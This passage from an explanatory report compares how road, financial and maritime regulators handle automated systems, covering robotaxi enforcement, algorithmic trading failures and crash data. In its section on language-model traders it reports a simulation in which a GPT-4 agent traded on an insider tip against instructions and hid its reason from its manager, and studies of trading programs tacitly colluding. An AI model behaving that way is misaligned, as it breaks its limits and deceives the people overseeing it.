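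Both cover systems that can perform the entire driving task within stated limits, even if a person must sometimes take over. A manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, which is a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from design to retirement. It must also present a safety case showing that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads.

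The obligations continue after approval. According to Holzer's *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles*, vehicles must store safety data, and the manufacturer must report accidents, critical situations and safety-relevant software faults, and regularly report mileage and operating time. In a car with no driver's seat, passengers must at least be able to request a stop.

Japan's representative told the World Forum that the drafts rely more on these three elements than on strict pass/fail tests, according to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Anyone can repeat a fixed test, but a company can tune its software to a known course, and no list of scenarios can cover everything that happens in a city. A safety case can cover much more, but its value depends on how well the official reading it understands the subject. UNECE's draft *ADS guidance and interpretation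 document* asks manufacturers to explain how they apply the idea of a competent and careful driver and does not presume that any one method is better than another, so two companies could judge their systems against different ideas of that driver.

What the United States does with the template may depend on the difference between tests and safety cases. In 2016, NHTSA refused to accept certifications that it could not check with a test, and it is now trying to write a driving standard that meets its governing statute's strict requirement of objectivity. Its first trials, at staged intersections, follow that approach. A safety case that an official has to weigh would not fit easily into a system in which manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

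Alongside the new instruments, the World Forum amended about 90 existing regulations so that they work for vehicles with automated systems, including those without driver controls (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*). Expert groups had screened the whole rulebook for this purpose. UNECE's *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) counts 92 proposed amendments across 88 regulations, on matters such as test modes and the different roles people in the car may have.

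NHTSA is doing this one standard at a time. IMO also screened its treaties first, but it put the solutions into a single code and left the old texts largely unchanged. The World Forum wrote new rules to examine whether the software drives well, which no old regulation covered. It also amended the old regulations that assumed a person in the front seat, such as the brake rules, which a driverless car would otherwise have failed.

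The groups were still working on marker lamps that would show other road users when a car is driving itself. NHTSA has also proposed allowing such lamps, in turquoise, in the United States. The lamps would help pedestrians who might otherwise try to make eye contact with a driver, but they would also show impatient motorists which cars are likely to brake if they cut in. An expert from Sentient Futures wanted the definition of "other road user" to include animals. Other experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and they put the matter off to a later meeting.

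The binding regulation is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect about a month after the vote, but the United Nations (2026) notified governments on July 30 that the text, numbered 185, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. Once it applies, a manufacturer with one approval can sell the same system in many countries. This removes some of the differences between national rules under the Vienna Convention, but each country will still make its own laws on where and how such cars may operate.

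### A robotaxi runs a red light

Suppose an empty robotaxi runs a red light in front of a police officer and nobody is hurt. A human driver would get a fine and a mark against their license, which in Britain usually means £100 and three penalty points.

Under an unamended traffic code, police have no one to punish when a driverless car breaks the law. This happened in San Bruno, California, in 2025, when a Waymo car made an illegal U-turn in front of officers. A DMV spokesman explained in the Miami Herald's *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) that a citation for a moving violation had to go to a licensed person and counted against that person's license. NHTSA's reading would not have helped, because it applied to standards for building cars, and a software driver has no license to lose or money to pay a fine.

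Rules that penalize a vehicle's owner still work when the car has no driver. Waymo received 4,178 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2025 and another 4,131 by July 19, 2026, with fines of nearly $1 million, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). Some places, including New York, also fine the owner when a camera catches a car running a red light. Under an unamended code, the owner can therefore be fined if a camera records the violation, but it's possible that no one can be penalized if an officer sees it.

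California closed the gap with a new document, the notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance. Under the California Legislature's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule may issue this notice to the car's manufacturer. The section could not operate until the DMV adopted regulations, which it did on April 28, 2026. The State Assembly's paper gives a start date of January 1, but the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets it at July 1.

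The officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration papers or hands it to a company representative at the scene. The manufacturer must then forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer has marked the driving as dangerous. The State Assembly's analysts saw a weakness in this process because the police need not send the DMV a copy, so the department depends on the manufacturer to report its own offense. A manufacturer that fails to forward the notice risks its permit, but only if someone discovers the failure.

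The notice carries no set penalty and creates no presumption that the car is unsafe. The company can contest the notice. The DMV reviews the incident, may ask for video and driving data, and decides whether the company has to fix something. In our red-light example, the likely result is a software change or no action.

Whether that is too lenient depends on what a penalty is for. A fine makes one driver more careful, while a software correction can change every car in the fleet overnight, and a £100 ticket would mean little to a company that carries more than a million passengers a month. Waymo's parking tickets rose sevenfold in a year, but its business in the city also grew fast, so the rise is weak evidence that small fines fail. The fairness objection is harder to answer, because a commuter who runs the same light is fined and the company is not.

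California's strongest sanction is its control over the permit. Until 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it seldom did. When Cruise's cars caused a series of disruptions in August 2023, the department settled for the company's agreement to halve its fleet. New regulations let the DMV limit how many cars a company runs, and where, when and in what weather they run. The department barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11, 2026, after its cars had repeatedly entered construction zones, and the ban lasts until the company shows that it has corrected the problem (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported the order). Such a ban costs a company far more than any ticket and is directed at the specific fault.

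Under the British Act, once it is fully in force, running the red light would be a traffic infraction, and the authorized company would be responsible for it. The regulator could investigate and, depending on what it found, order the company to fix the problem, fine it, or change, suspend or withdraw its authorization. The licensed operator would be responsible for its own failures, such as neglecting to monitor the car. A passenger in the back would face no penalty. Both schemes send the matter to a regulator who can look for a pattern, which makes them more alike than their origins suggest. The British scheme adds the power to fine and, for a car with someone in the front seat, a clear rule on that person's liability.

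| Who answers for the red light? | Unamended code | California since July 2026 | UK Act once in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person is driving | The driver | The driver | The driver |
| The car drives itself with nobody in the driver's seat | Nobody, unless owners are liable for camera fines | The manufacturer, through a notice with no set fine | The authorized company |
| The car drives itself with a person in the driver's seat | Probably that person | The manufacturer can receive a notice, but the section gives the person no immunity | The authorized company, until the time to take over runs out |

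California has also written a few conduct rules that don't apply to human drivers. Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars by electronic message, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must also answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds. Waymo had left one such call on hold for 53 minutes during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025. The company has these duties because nobody in the car could carry them out.

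The red-light case still has no good answer when a remote driver, a person at a distant screen, has taken over the steering. Section 38752 applies only while the autonomous technology is engaged, so the officer might have no ground for a notice to the manufacturer. There would be a human driver to ticket, but that person may be in another country. California requires remote drivers to hold a driver's license, and the DMV has confirmed that a foreign one will do.

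## What did financial regulators do when algorithms took over trading?

Algorithms traded alongside humans in financial markets long before self-driving cars shared roads with human drivers. In the 1980s, brokers on futures exchanges traded by shouting in a pit, and the rules were written for them. Some rules governed which trades a broker could make from the pit's top step, and others required brokers to record certain orders in non-erasable ink. In *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, called this a framework "premised on natural persons and human decision-making speeds".

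The Chicago exchange CME opened an electronic trading platform, Globex, in 1992. By October 2014, more than 95% of futures trading on American exchanges was electronic, according to the CFTC's data. Automated systems were on at least one side of trades making up over 60% of total volume and at least 38% of volume in agricultural products.

Exchanges did not need a new conduct rule for algorithms trading with people or with each other. Most electronic exchanges fill the order with the best price first and, among equal prices, the order that arrived first. This rule treats people and machines alike, but it rewards speed, which mattered much less when all traders were human. Algorithms also brought benefits that regulators did not want to lose. *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020), from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market,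 credits them with improving many measures of market quality in normal conditions, though some types may make periods of stress worse.

The bans on manipulation also continued to apply to everyone. A trader who places large orders intending to cancel them, so that others misjudge supply or demand, is spoofing. In 2010 Congress banned spoofing by name in futures markets, in words that cover orders from a person or a program. The following year a trader named Michael Coscia used two programs to spoof automatically and made about $1.4 million in under three months. A jury convicted him in 2015. Prosecutors had to prove intent, and his instructions for the software were evidence of it. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for orders that would act like a decoy.

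The EU's Market Abuse Regulation relies less on intent. It covers orders that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals, and it explicitly mentions algorithmic strategies.

### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered in about half an hour. CFTC and SEC staff published the fullest official account that September in a joint report, which is listed in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

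Prices were already falling that day because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company used an algorithm set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of this size by the same company had taken more than five hours.

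The selling algorithm set its pace by trading volume, which turned out to be a bad guide. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45 p.m., they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The algorithm counted these trades as volume. With a 9% target, it would sell 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 changed hands, and 4,500 after a minute in which 50,000 did, even if no new buyer had appeared. Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints the joint report's lessons, including a warning that high volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price.

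By then the E-mini buy orders waiting on the exchange had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. At 2:45:28 an automatic control at CME paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers came back and the price began to rise.

Individual shares then had their own crisis. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause when prices moved strangely, so that a person could check what was happening. This was sensible for each firm, but so many paused at once that few buyers were left. Some customers' orders to sell at any price were matched with one-cent placeholder bids that nobody had expected to be used. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), cancelled those trades.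 They had chosen the 60% cutoff after the event, and an investor who had sold at 59% below the earlier price got no help.

The official account has been disputed. CME said the fund's order was legitimate and made up less than 9% of E-mini volume during its execution. The joint report also did not mention Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house near London. In 2015 American prosecutors charged him with placing large deceptive sell orders on that day and many others, and he later pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing.

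In a survey the month after the crash, over 80% of American retail financial advisers named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main contributors to it. *The Flash Crash*, a study by Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues, tested this explanation with records of every E-mini trade on May 6 and the three days before. High-frequency traders had traded the same way on all four days. They held small inventories, traded in large volume, and accepted other people's offers more often than they supplied their own. On May 6, however, those selling for longer-term reasons briefly far outnumbered the buyers, and opportunistic traders bought the excess only at a very large discount. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash.

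The study covers one contract over four days, so it provides little evidence about the collapse in individual shares. It also doesn't show that the fast traders were harmless, because behavior that is fine on an ordinary day may be harmful when buyers are scarce. But it weakens the case for a rule aimed at machines that act abnormally, since these machines did nothing unusual.

### Limits on everyone, and a duty for brokers

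American authorities first limited price moves, regardless of who caused them. Within weeks of the crash, the chair of the SEC told Congress that the agency was working with the exchanges on a way to pause trading in any stock whose price moved too far. A pilot that summer paused trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

Since 2013 the exchanges have used price bands instead. For most large companies' shares, the band is normally 5% above and below the average price of the last five minutes. Shares can't trade outside the band, and if the price stays at its edge for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. Circuit breakers also halt the whole market for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day and again at 13%, and close it for the day at 20%.

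Price bands and circuit breakers work without anyone having to decide whether a trader is an algorithm. The bands would have prevented the one-cent trades of 2010, and the circuit breakers halted the market four times in March 2020. But pausing some securities can disrupt trading in others. On August 24, 2015, the bands triggered nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 stocks and exchange-traded products, and traders struggled to value funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading.

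The second measure was the SEC's Market Access Rule, or Rule 15c3-5, published in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). Some brokers had been letting customers send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identity. The rule requires brokers to screen orders before they reach the market, which effectively prohibits this "naked" access, as FINRA's *Market Access* explains. A broker's systems must be reasonably designed to block mistaken orders and any that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year.

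The SEC extended its existing rules by adding to the duties of brokers, who already stood between customers and the exchange. It did not create a category for algorithms, so an order typed by a person goes through the same checks as one from a machine.

### One server out of eight

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares, showed how much the rule depended on the firm. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure back nine years to 2003, when Knight stopped using Power Peg, a function in the software that sent its orders to exchanges, but left the code on its servers. A counter had stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

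In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on August 1. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting in each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. From 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and no one acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

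Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated the old function, which had no counter, so it kept buying or selling for orders that were already complete. While the system was still trading, Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which made them run the old function too.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. It ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions and lost over $460 million. The account where the positions accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order.

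The Market Access Rule had been in force for more than a year. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met it, mainly by listing its existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. They had not considered what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. The previous October, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market, and it had responded by fixing that particular fault. A duty to have "reasonably designed" controls leaves the firm to judge whether it has anticipated enough of what could go wrong.

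The rule did make clear who was responsible for the losses. Knight paid $12 million to settle, and WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* identifies the case as the first SEC enforcement action under the rule. The SEC also found that Knight had broken the ordinary rules on short sales, the sale of shares one does not own, although no person had decided to sell short. It called the violations willful, which in American securities law requires only that the firm knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule. Because the offense is the firm's failure to control its systems, brokerage law largely avoids the gap that British hacking law may leave.

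FINRA later extended another old requirement, that traders register and pass an exam, to people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists the rule that made this change among its resources.

### Europe defines the algorithm

Germany took a different approach with its High-Frequency Trading Act of 2013, which required high-frequency firms to have a license even if they traded only their own money, and required firms to mark orders generated by an algorithm. The EU adopted similar rules in its general markets law, MiFID II, which has applied since January 2018. MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically decides details such as an order's timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. The definition excludes software that only chooses which exchange receives an order.

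Article 17 of MiFID II requires investment firms that trade this way to have suitable controls and to notify their regulators, who can ask for details of a strategy and its limits. A technical standard known as RTS 6 sets out what the controls must include. The difference from the American rule is clearest if we apply both to Knight's mistakes:

| What went wrong at Knight | Market Access Rule | RTS 6 |
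|---|---|---|
| Nobody retested the old function after changing it | General duty to have reasonable controls | The firm must test before launch and before a substantial update |
| The new software went live without a second check | Same general duty | A designated senior person must approve the launch, with preset limits on orders and positions |
| The router repeated completed orders | Controls must catch duplicate orders | The system must shut a strategy off after a set number of repeats until a person restarts it |
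| Staff did not know when to disconnect | Same general duty | The firm needs a kill function to cancel all its outstanding orders, and alerts within five seconds |

These provisions supplement other rules, relying on the rest of MiFID II for licensing and on the Market Abuse Regulation for bans on manipulation. They are also more detailed than the American rule. An inspector can ask to see the kill function, while an argument about reasonable design under the American rule may not arise until something has failed.

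Detailed rules still leave room for error. Britain kept the EU's rules on algorithmic trading after leaving the bloc, yet on May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares mistakenly created a basket worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion, but the rest went to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the day. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion, about 24 times the intended amount, before the trader cancelled the order, and some European share indices dropped for a few minutes. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that the trader could dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all of it, and that no control rejected the whole basket. Because a person made the mistake and a machine carried it out, a rule that applied to only one of them would not have covered the whole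 event.

Such cases show how controls fail, but not how often they work. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, reviewed the algorithmic trading rules in 2021 and found no fundamental problem with them, relying heavily on what firms and national regulators told it. It could not compare firms under the rules with similar firms outside them, because MiFID II took effect throughout the EU on one day, together with many other changes to trading. Germany's earlier start offers a better comparison, but the German law also covered foreign firms that traded on German exchanges, and crashes are too rare for a few years of data to show whether the law prevented any.

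### The rulebook the CFTC abandoned

The CFTC considered both approaches in turn. Its 2015 proposal, Regulation AT, would have required controls at the trading firm, its broker and the exchange, along with standards for testing algorithms. Some firms that traded only their own money would have had to register for the first time. The commissioners voted unanimously to release the proposal for public comment.

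The part of the proposal that drew the most opposition concerned source code, the text of the trading programs, which is often a firm's most valuable secret. Firms would have had to keep every version in a repository under the CFTC's general record-keeping rule. The National Law Review's *CFTC Issues Sweeping Proposed Rulemaking Regarding Automated Trading* pointed out that this rule makes records open to inspection.

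The CFTC revised the plan in November 2016 by a vote of 2 to 1. Staff would need the commissioners' approval before asking for code, firms could rely on their brokers' controls, and the rules would cover only firms trading at least 20,000 contracts a day. FIA (2016), the futures industry's association, reported an estimate that this would include about 120 firms, 50 of which would have to register for the first time. The CFTC's chairman, Tim Massad, argued that "nobody should be able to hide behind their machines" and that traders working at human speed should not face closer surveillance than those who use machines.

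Giancarlo (2016), in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo*, objected that the CFTC could already obtain code with a subpoena, which lets the owner challenge the scope and manner of the request. The new procedure would remove that protection, and he saw no gain in speed because both methods required a vote of the commissioners. He also doubted that the agency could keep the code safe, noting that its servers had crashed in an attack a few days earlier.

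Massad's principle of equal surveillance is sound, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Regulators can question a human trader about a strategy, and the closest equivalent for a program is to read it or question its author. Giancarlo's point about speed is also strong, but he left open how staff could study a program before they had grounds to suspect anyone, which is when surveillance is most useful. Reading the code at the owner's premises, an idea Giancarlo mentioned, might have largely met both concerns.

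The CFTC voted 3 to 2 in June 2020 to drop the whole proposal. In *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), it rejected mandatory registration for firms that held no customer money, access to code without a subpoena, and prescriptive lists of controls. Heath Tarbert, the chairman by then, argued that the 2015 list would have fixed the controls as they stood that year, while futures volumes had since grown by more than half. He also thought exchanges understood the risks better than the regulator did.

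The CFTC replaced it with three principles for exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading, it must apply controls to all electronic orders before they trade, and it must tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The CFTC treats rules and controls as sufficient if they are "reasonably designed", the same phrase the SEC used for brokers.

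In his *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rostin Behnam Regarding Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2020), Behnam complained that the CFTC had reduced more than six pages of proposed rules to three sentences. He questioned what the principles added, since the agency had said that exchanges already dealt with most, if not all, of the risks. He pointed to April 20 of that year, when the price of an oil contract fell by more than $39 in 20 minutes and ended the day below zero. Automatic controls like those in the proposed Regulation AT had triggered that day, and the CFTC withdrew that proposal before its staff could study how well the controls had worked. Behnam later chaired the agency for four years, and the short principles stayed in place.

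Another commissioner, Brian Quintenz, believed that firms' self-interest already dealt with many, if not all, of the risks. Knight's case weakens that view, since the firm had a strong financial reason to avoid a $460 million loss and still skipped a second check. An episode in 2019 better supports relying on principles. Message traffic in one interest rate contract reportedly rose tenfold, and the exchange raised its penalties for excessive messages and cut off repeat offenders without waiting for the CFTC. Behnam thought the exchange had acted well, but that a rule requiring message limits could have prevented the episode.

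### When the trader is a language model

The existing rules were written for programs that follow a fixed strategy, but an AI agent can change its strategy as it trades. Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, that connected agents at different firms could start to behave alike.

An agent based on a language model easily fits MiFID II's definition of algorithmic trading, but it is harder to test. If the fund that sold 75,000 contracts in 2010 had given the order to such an agent, the agent might have noticed the falling price and stopped, which the fund's algorithm could not do. But the agent might also act differently under the same conditions, so a successful test is weaker evidence of how it will trade the next day. RTS 6 requires new tests after a substantial update, and it is unclear whether that includes a change in what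 the agent remembers. The Market Access Rule works better for such agents because it requires checks on their orders, not on the reasoning behind them.

Intent is another difficulty, because an agent's owner may have asked only for a profit, whereas Coscia had asked for a decoy. In a 2023 simulation by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4 received a tip about a merger. Although it had been told that insider trading was forbidden, it usually traded on the tip and then hid the reason from its manager. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found in simulations that trading programs that learn by trial and error can come to limit competition and share higher profits without communicating, a risk that researchers have also studied in retail pricing software. A ban that requires intent or an agreement could miss both cases. The European test of misleading signals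 would still cover an agent that spoofed, but it would not clearly cover programs that limit competition in this way.

Regulators have mostly extended their existing rules to AI. FINRA told brokers in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. In its December 2025 oversight report, it warned that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond their authority, and suggested that firms track what agents do and decide where a person should step in. ESMA stated in 2024 that a firm's management remains responsible whether people or AI tools make the decisions. The FCA said in 2025 that it did not plan new rules for AI. The SEC proposed new rules in 2023 on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive technology, but withdrew them in June 2025.

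These statements are directed at firms. A private investor who lets an AI agent trade through an ordinary brokerage account is not an investment firm, so Article 17 does not require the investor to test the agent or have a way to stop it. The broker must still screen the orders and can block one that is far too large, but many small, foolish orders would probably go through.

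## What has been measured where humans and machines share the same space?

Lawmakers wrote most of these rules before anyone had measured how people and machines behave around each other. Robotaxis now supply the most data, because American operators have to report their crashes to NHTSA and Waymo also publishes how far its cars drive.

### Robotaxis and human drivers

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had, whoever was at fault, with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Its cars had about 183 crashes that injured someone, compared with about 1,024 expected of human drivers, and about three that caused serious injury or death, compared with an expected 58.

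The human crash figure is an estimate that depends on several choices. Waymo's researchers start from police reports and leave out freeways. They raise the number of injury crashes because, by a federal estimate, 32% of them are never reported to the police. They also give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, which tend to be busy.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a driver from 2021 to 2024. Robotaxi companies had to report even scratches, whereas many human drivers never report a dented bumper. So the researchers read the companies' crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police.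 They found 64 Waymo crashes that met or might have met this standard, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with a statistical uncertainty range of about 60% to 75%.

The judgments in this check were independent, but the mileage data came from Waymo. The size of the result also depends heavily on the human benchmark, which for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's comparison and 1.27 in Teoh and colleagues'. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in that gap. Most of the rest is probably due to geography, because the institute's region includes Oakland and other surrounding areas. Waymo had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the city by its own figures and 76% fewer by the institute's, so the direction of the result is much more certain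 than its size.

Insurance claims are a third measure. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a comparison covering 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Compared with newer human-driven cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

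Some of the advantage on injuries comes from having fewer people in the cars, not from better driving. About half of the Waymo cars in the institute's 64 crashes were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared crashes of automated cars from every reporting company with a national sample of crashes of human-driven cars and calculated that empty cars explain about 42% of the apparent gap in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the institute's data, but human drivers would have had only about one over the same 50 million miles, so the difference shows little.

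Beating the average driver is also an easier standard than matching the careful and competent driver of the British Act, and Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate than humans' does not by itself make a robotaxi service safe. The results do not cover other companies either. The researchers counted 41 crashes involving Cruise's driverless cars that they considered reportable or possibly reportable, but could not calculate a rate without comparable mileage data.

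### The crashes that remain

Waymo has cut some kinds of crash much more than others. Its cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, against an expected 169 for human drivers. Rear-end crashes therefore make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers.

Better software can nearly stop a car from hitting others from behind, but it does much less to stop others from hitting it. In the institute's data on two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle twice and were rear-ended 13 times. Per mile, they rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did. They were rear-ended about 40% less often, though that estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with no difference.

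Human drivers get hit from behind at least as often as robotaxis, so the figures don't support some drivers' suspicion that robotaxis invite rear-end crashes by braking unexpectedly. But in sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, Jang found that the automated car was standing still at impact in 65% of cases, against 6% for human-driven vehicles in the same position. The automated car may have stopped in time to soften the crash, or it may have stopped where other drivers expected it to keep moving, but the reports don't show which.

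The companies write those reports, so they need to be read with care. Jang had a language model read the descriptions, and it recognized only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. Teoh and colleagues relied on the same kind of description to judge who hit whom. But when Jang repeated the rear-end comparison using only the contact data, the automated car was still hit about eight times as often as it hit another vehicle.

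### School buses

Crash counts leave out cars that break a rule without hitting anyone. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the children are clear. Some Waymo cars slowed or stopped and then drove past anyway, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That would have been good driving around a parked delivery van, but the software evidently did not always treat a school bus with its stop arm out differently.

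NHTSA began investigating in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around a school bus. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on December 10. A robotaxi recall can be a software update, and Waymo told NHTSA that it had already finished this one on November 17. On November 6, 2026, the agency opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update was finished. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the agency's filing, which refers to "a large number of reported incidents" but gives no public total.

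The timing suggests that the update did not fully work, but it doesn't show that the cars got worse, because Waymo was driving many more miles by then and schools had started to watch for its cars. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Austin's schools recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's reported six, and that Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March. Human drivers pass stopped buses too, so a fair comparison would require knowing how many stopped buses each group met.

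### One car in a traffic jam

Machines can also change how the people around them drive. In an experiment that Raphael Stern and colleagues published in 2018, about 20 people drove around a single-lane circular track in Arizona. Stop-and-go waves formed without any obstruction because each driver braked a little harder than the one in front. The researchers then switched one car to automatic speed control. It held a steady speed and let the gap ahead of it absorb the wave, which smoothed the traffic behind it. Fuel use fell by up to about 40%.

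In November 2022, a consortium of American universities called CIRCLES tried the idea on a real highway, using 100 cars with modified cruise control in the morning rush on Interstate 24 near Nashville. The team estimated fuel savings of roughly 15% to 20% close to the controlled cars. That estimate is less certain than the one from the track, because traffic changes from day to day and other drivers could overtake or cut in, which nobody could do on the track. All 100 cars had a person at the wheel, so the test concerned driver assistance, not driverless cars.

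### Software and crews at sea

No fleet of crewless ships has a record like Waymo's, so most of the evidence about software at sea comes from simulation. The ship model in *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* collided in 3% to 4% of encounters with a vessel that ignored the rules. The model itself followed the rules on 95% of voyages when simulating container ships and 85% when simulating tankers. The tankers mostly failed to give way in crossings, and allowing them 15 more seconds to maneuver raised their overall compliance to 92%.

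A programmer's choice of a few seconds can therefore decide whether a ship obeys the collision regulations. Lighthouse (2023) reported Swedish simulations in which varying a limited number of settings also made ships act differently in the same situation. It concluded that other vessels might find autonomous ships hard to predict. Ships from two makers could both follow the regulations and still give a watching officer different signals.

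Navigators may react badly to a ship that behaves oddly. In *Navigator Responses to Safety Challenges in Autonomous Maritime Systems* (2025), Baldvinsson put seven experienced navigators in a simulator with a vessel that departed from normal practice. All seven thought it was breaking the rules, and most had little trust in it. The sample is too small to estimate how common these reactions are, and the vessel did not run real collision-avoidance software, but the result fits the worry that legal conduct can look like misconduct to navigators on other ships.

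Human crews also break the written rules, although the measured rate varies by study and location. Fraunhofer CML's *AIS-based Collision Avoidance Behaviour Assessment* (2025) used position broadcasts to grade every encounter that the container ship Maersk Brownsville had in 2023. It found breaches in 8 of 305, five by the ship itself and three by other vessels. For a second ship, the Weser Stahl, it found 5 breaches in 120 encounters, all by the other vessel. The combined rate is about 3%. But 395 of the 425 encounters were overtakings, which are simpler than crossings, and the method covers only vessels that broadcast their position.

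In the summer of 2018, student observers rode a small Norwegian passenger ferry across a busy strait because engineers planned to replace it with an autonomous one. Other vessels were on a crossing course on 3,152 trips, and on 279 of those, about 9%, the observers recorded a rule breach or other risky behavior. In 165 cases, the other boat failed to give way although the ferry was on its starboard side. There were no collisions. Small boats seem to break the rules more often than larger ones.

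The ferry's captain usually waited or passed behind the other vessel. Incidents were riskier when the ferry held its course and speed, as Rule 17 requires of the vessel with priority. A crewless ferry that kept its right of way might therefore have done worse in that strait than a captain who yielded.

Hagen, Knutsen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of COLREG-relevant parameters from historical AIS-data*, extracted typical maneuvers from several years of Norwegian ship tracks to help turn phrases such as "safe distance" into numbers. They kept only encounters in which the vessel that had to give way did so. That made sense for their purpose, but software trained only on these encounters would have no examples of skippers who didn't give way. They also found that the type of encounter and the amount of land nearby influenced crews most, so a distance that is normal in open water may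 be wrong in a fjord.

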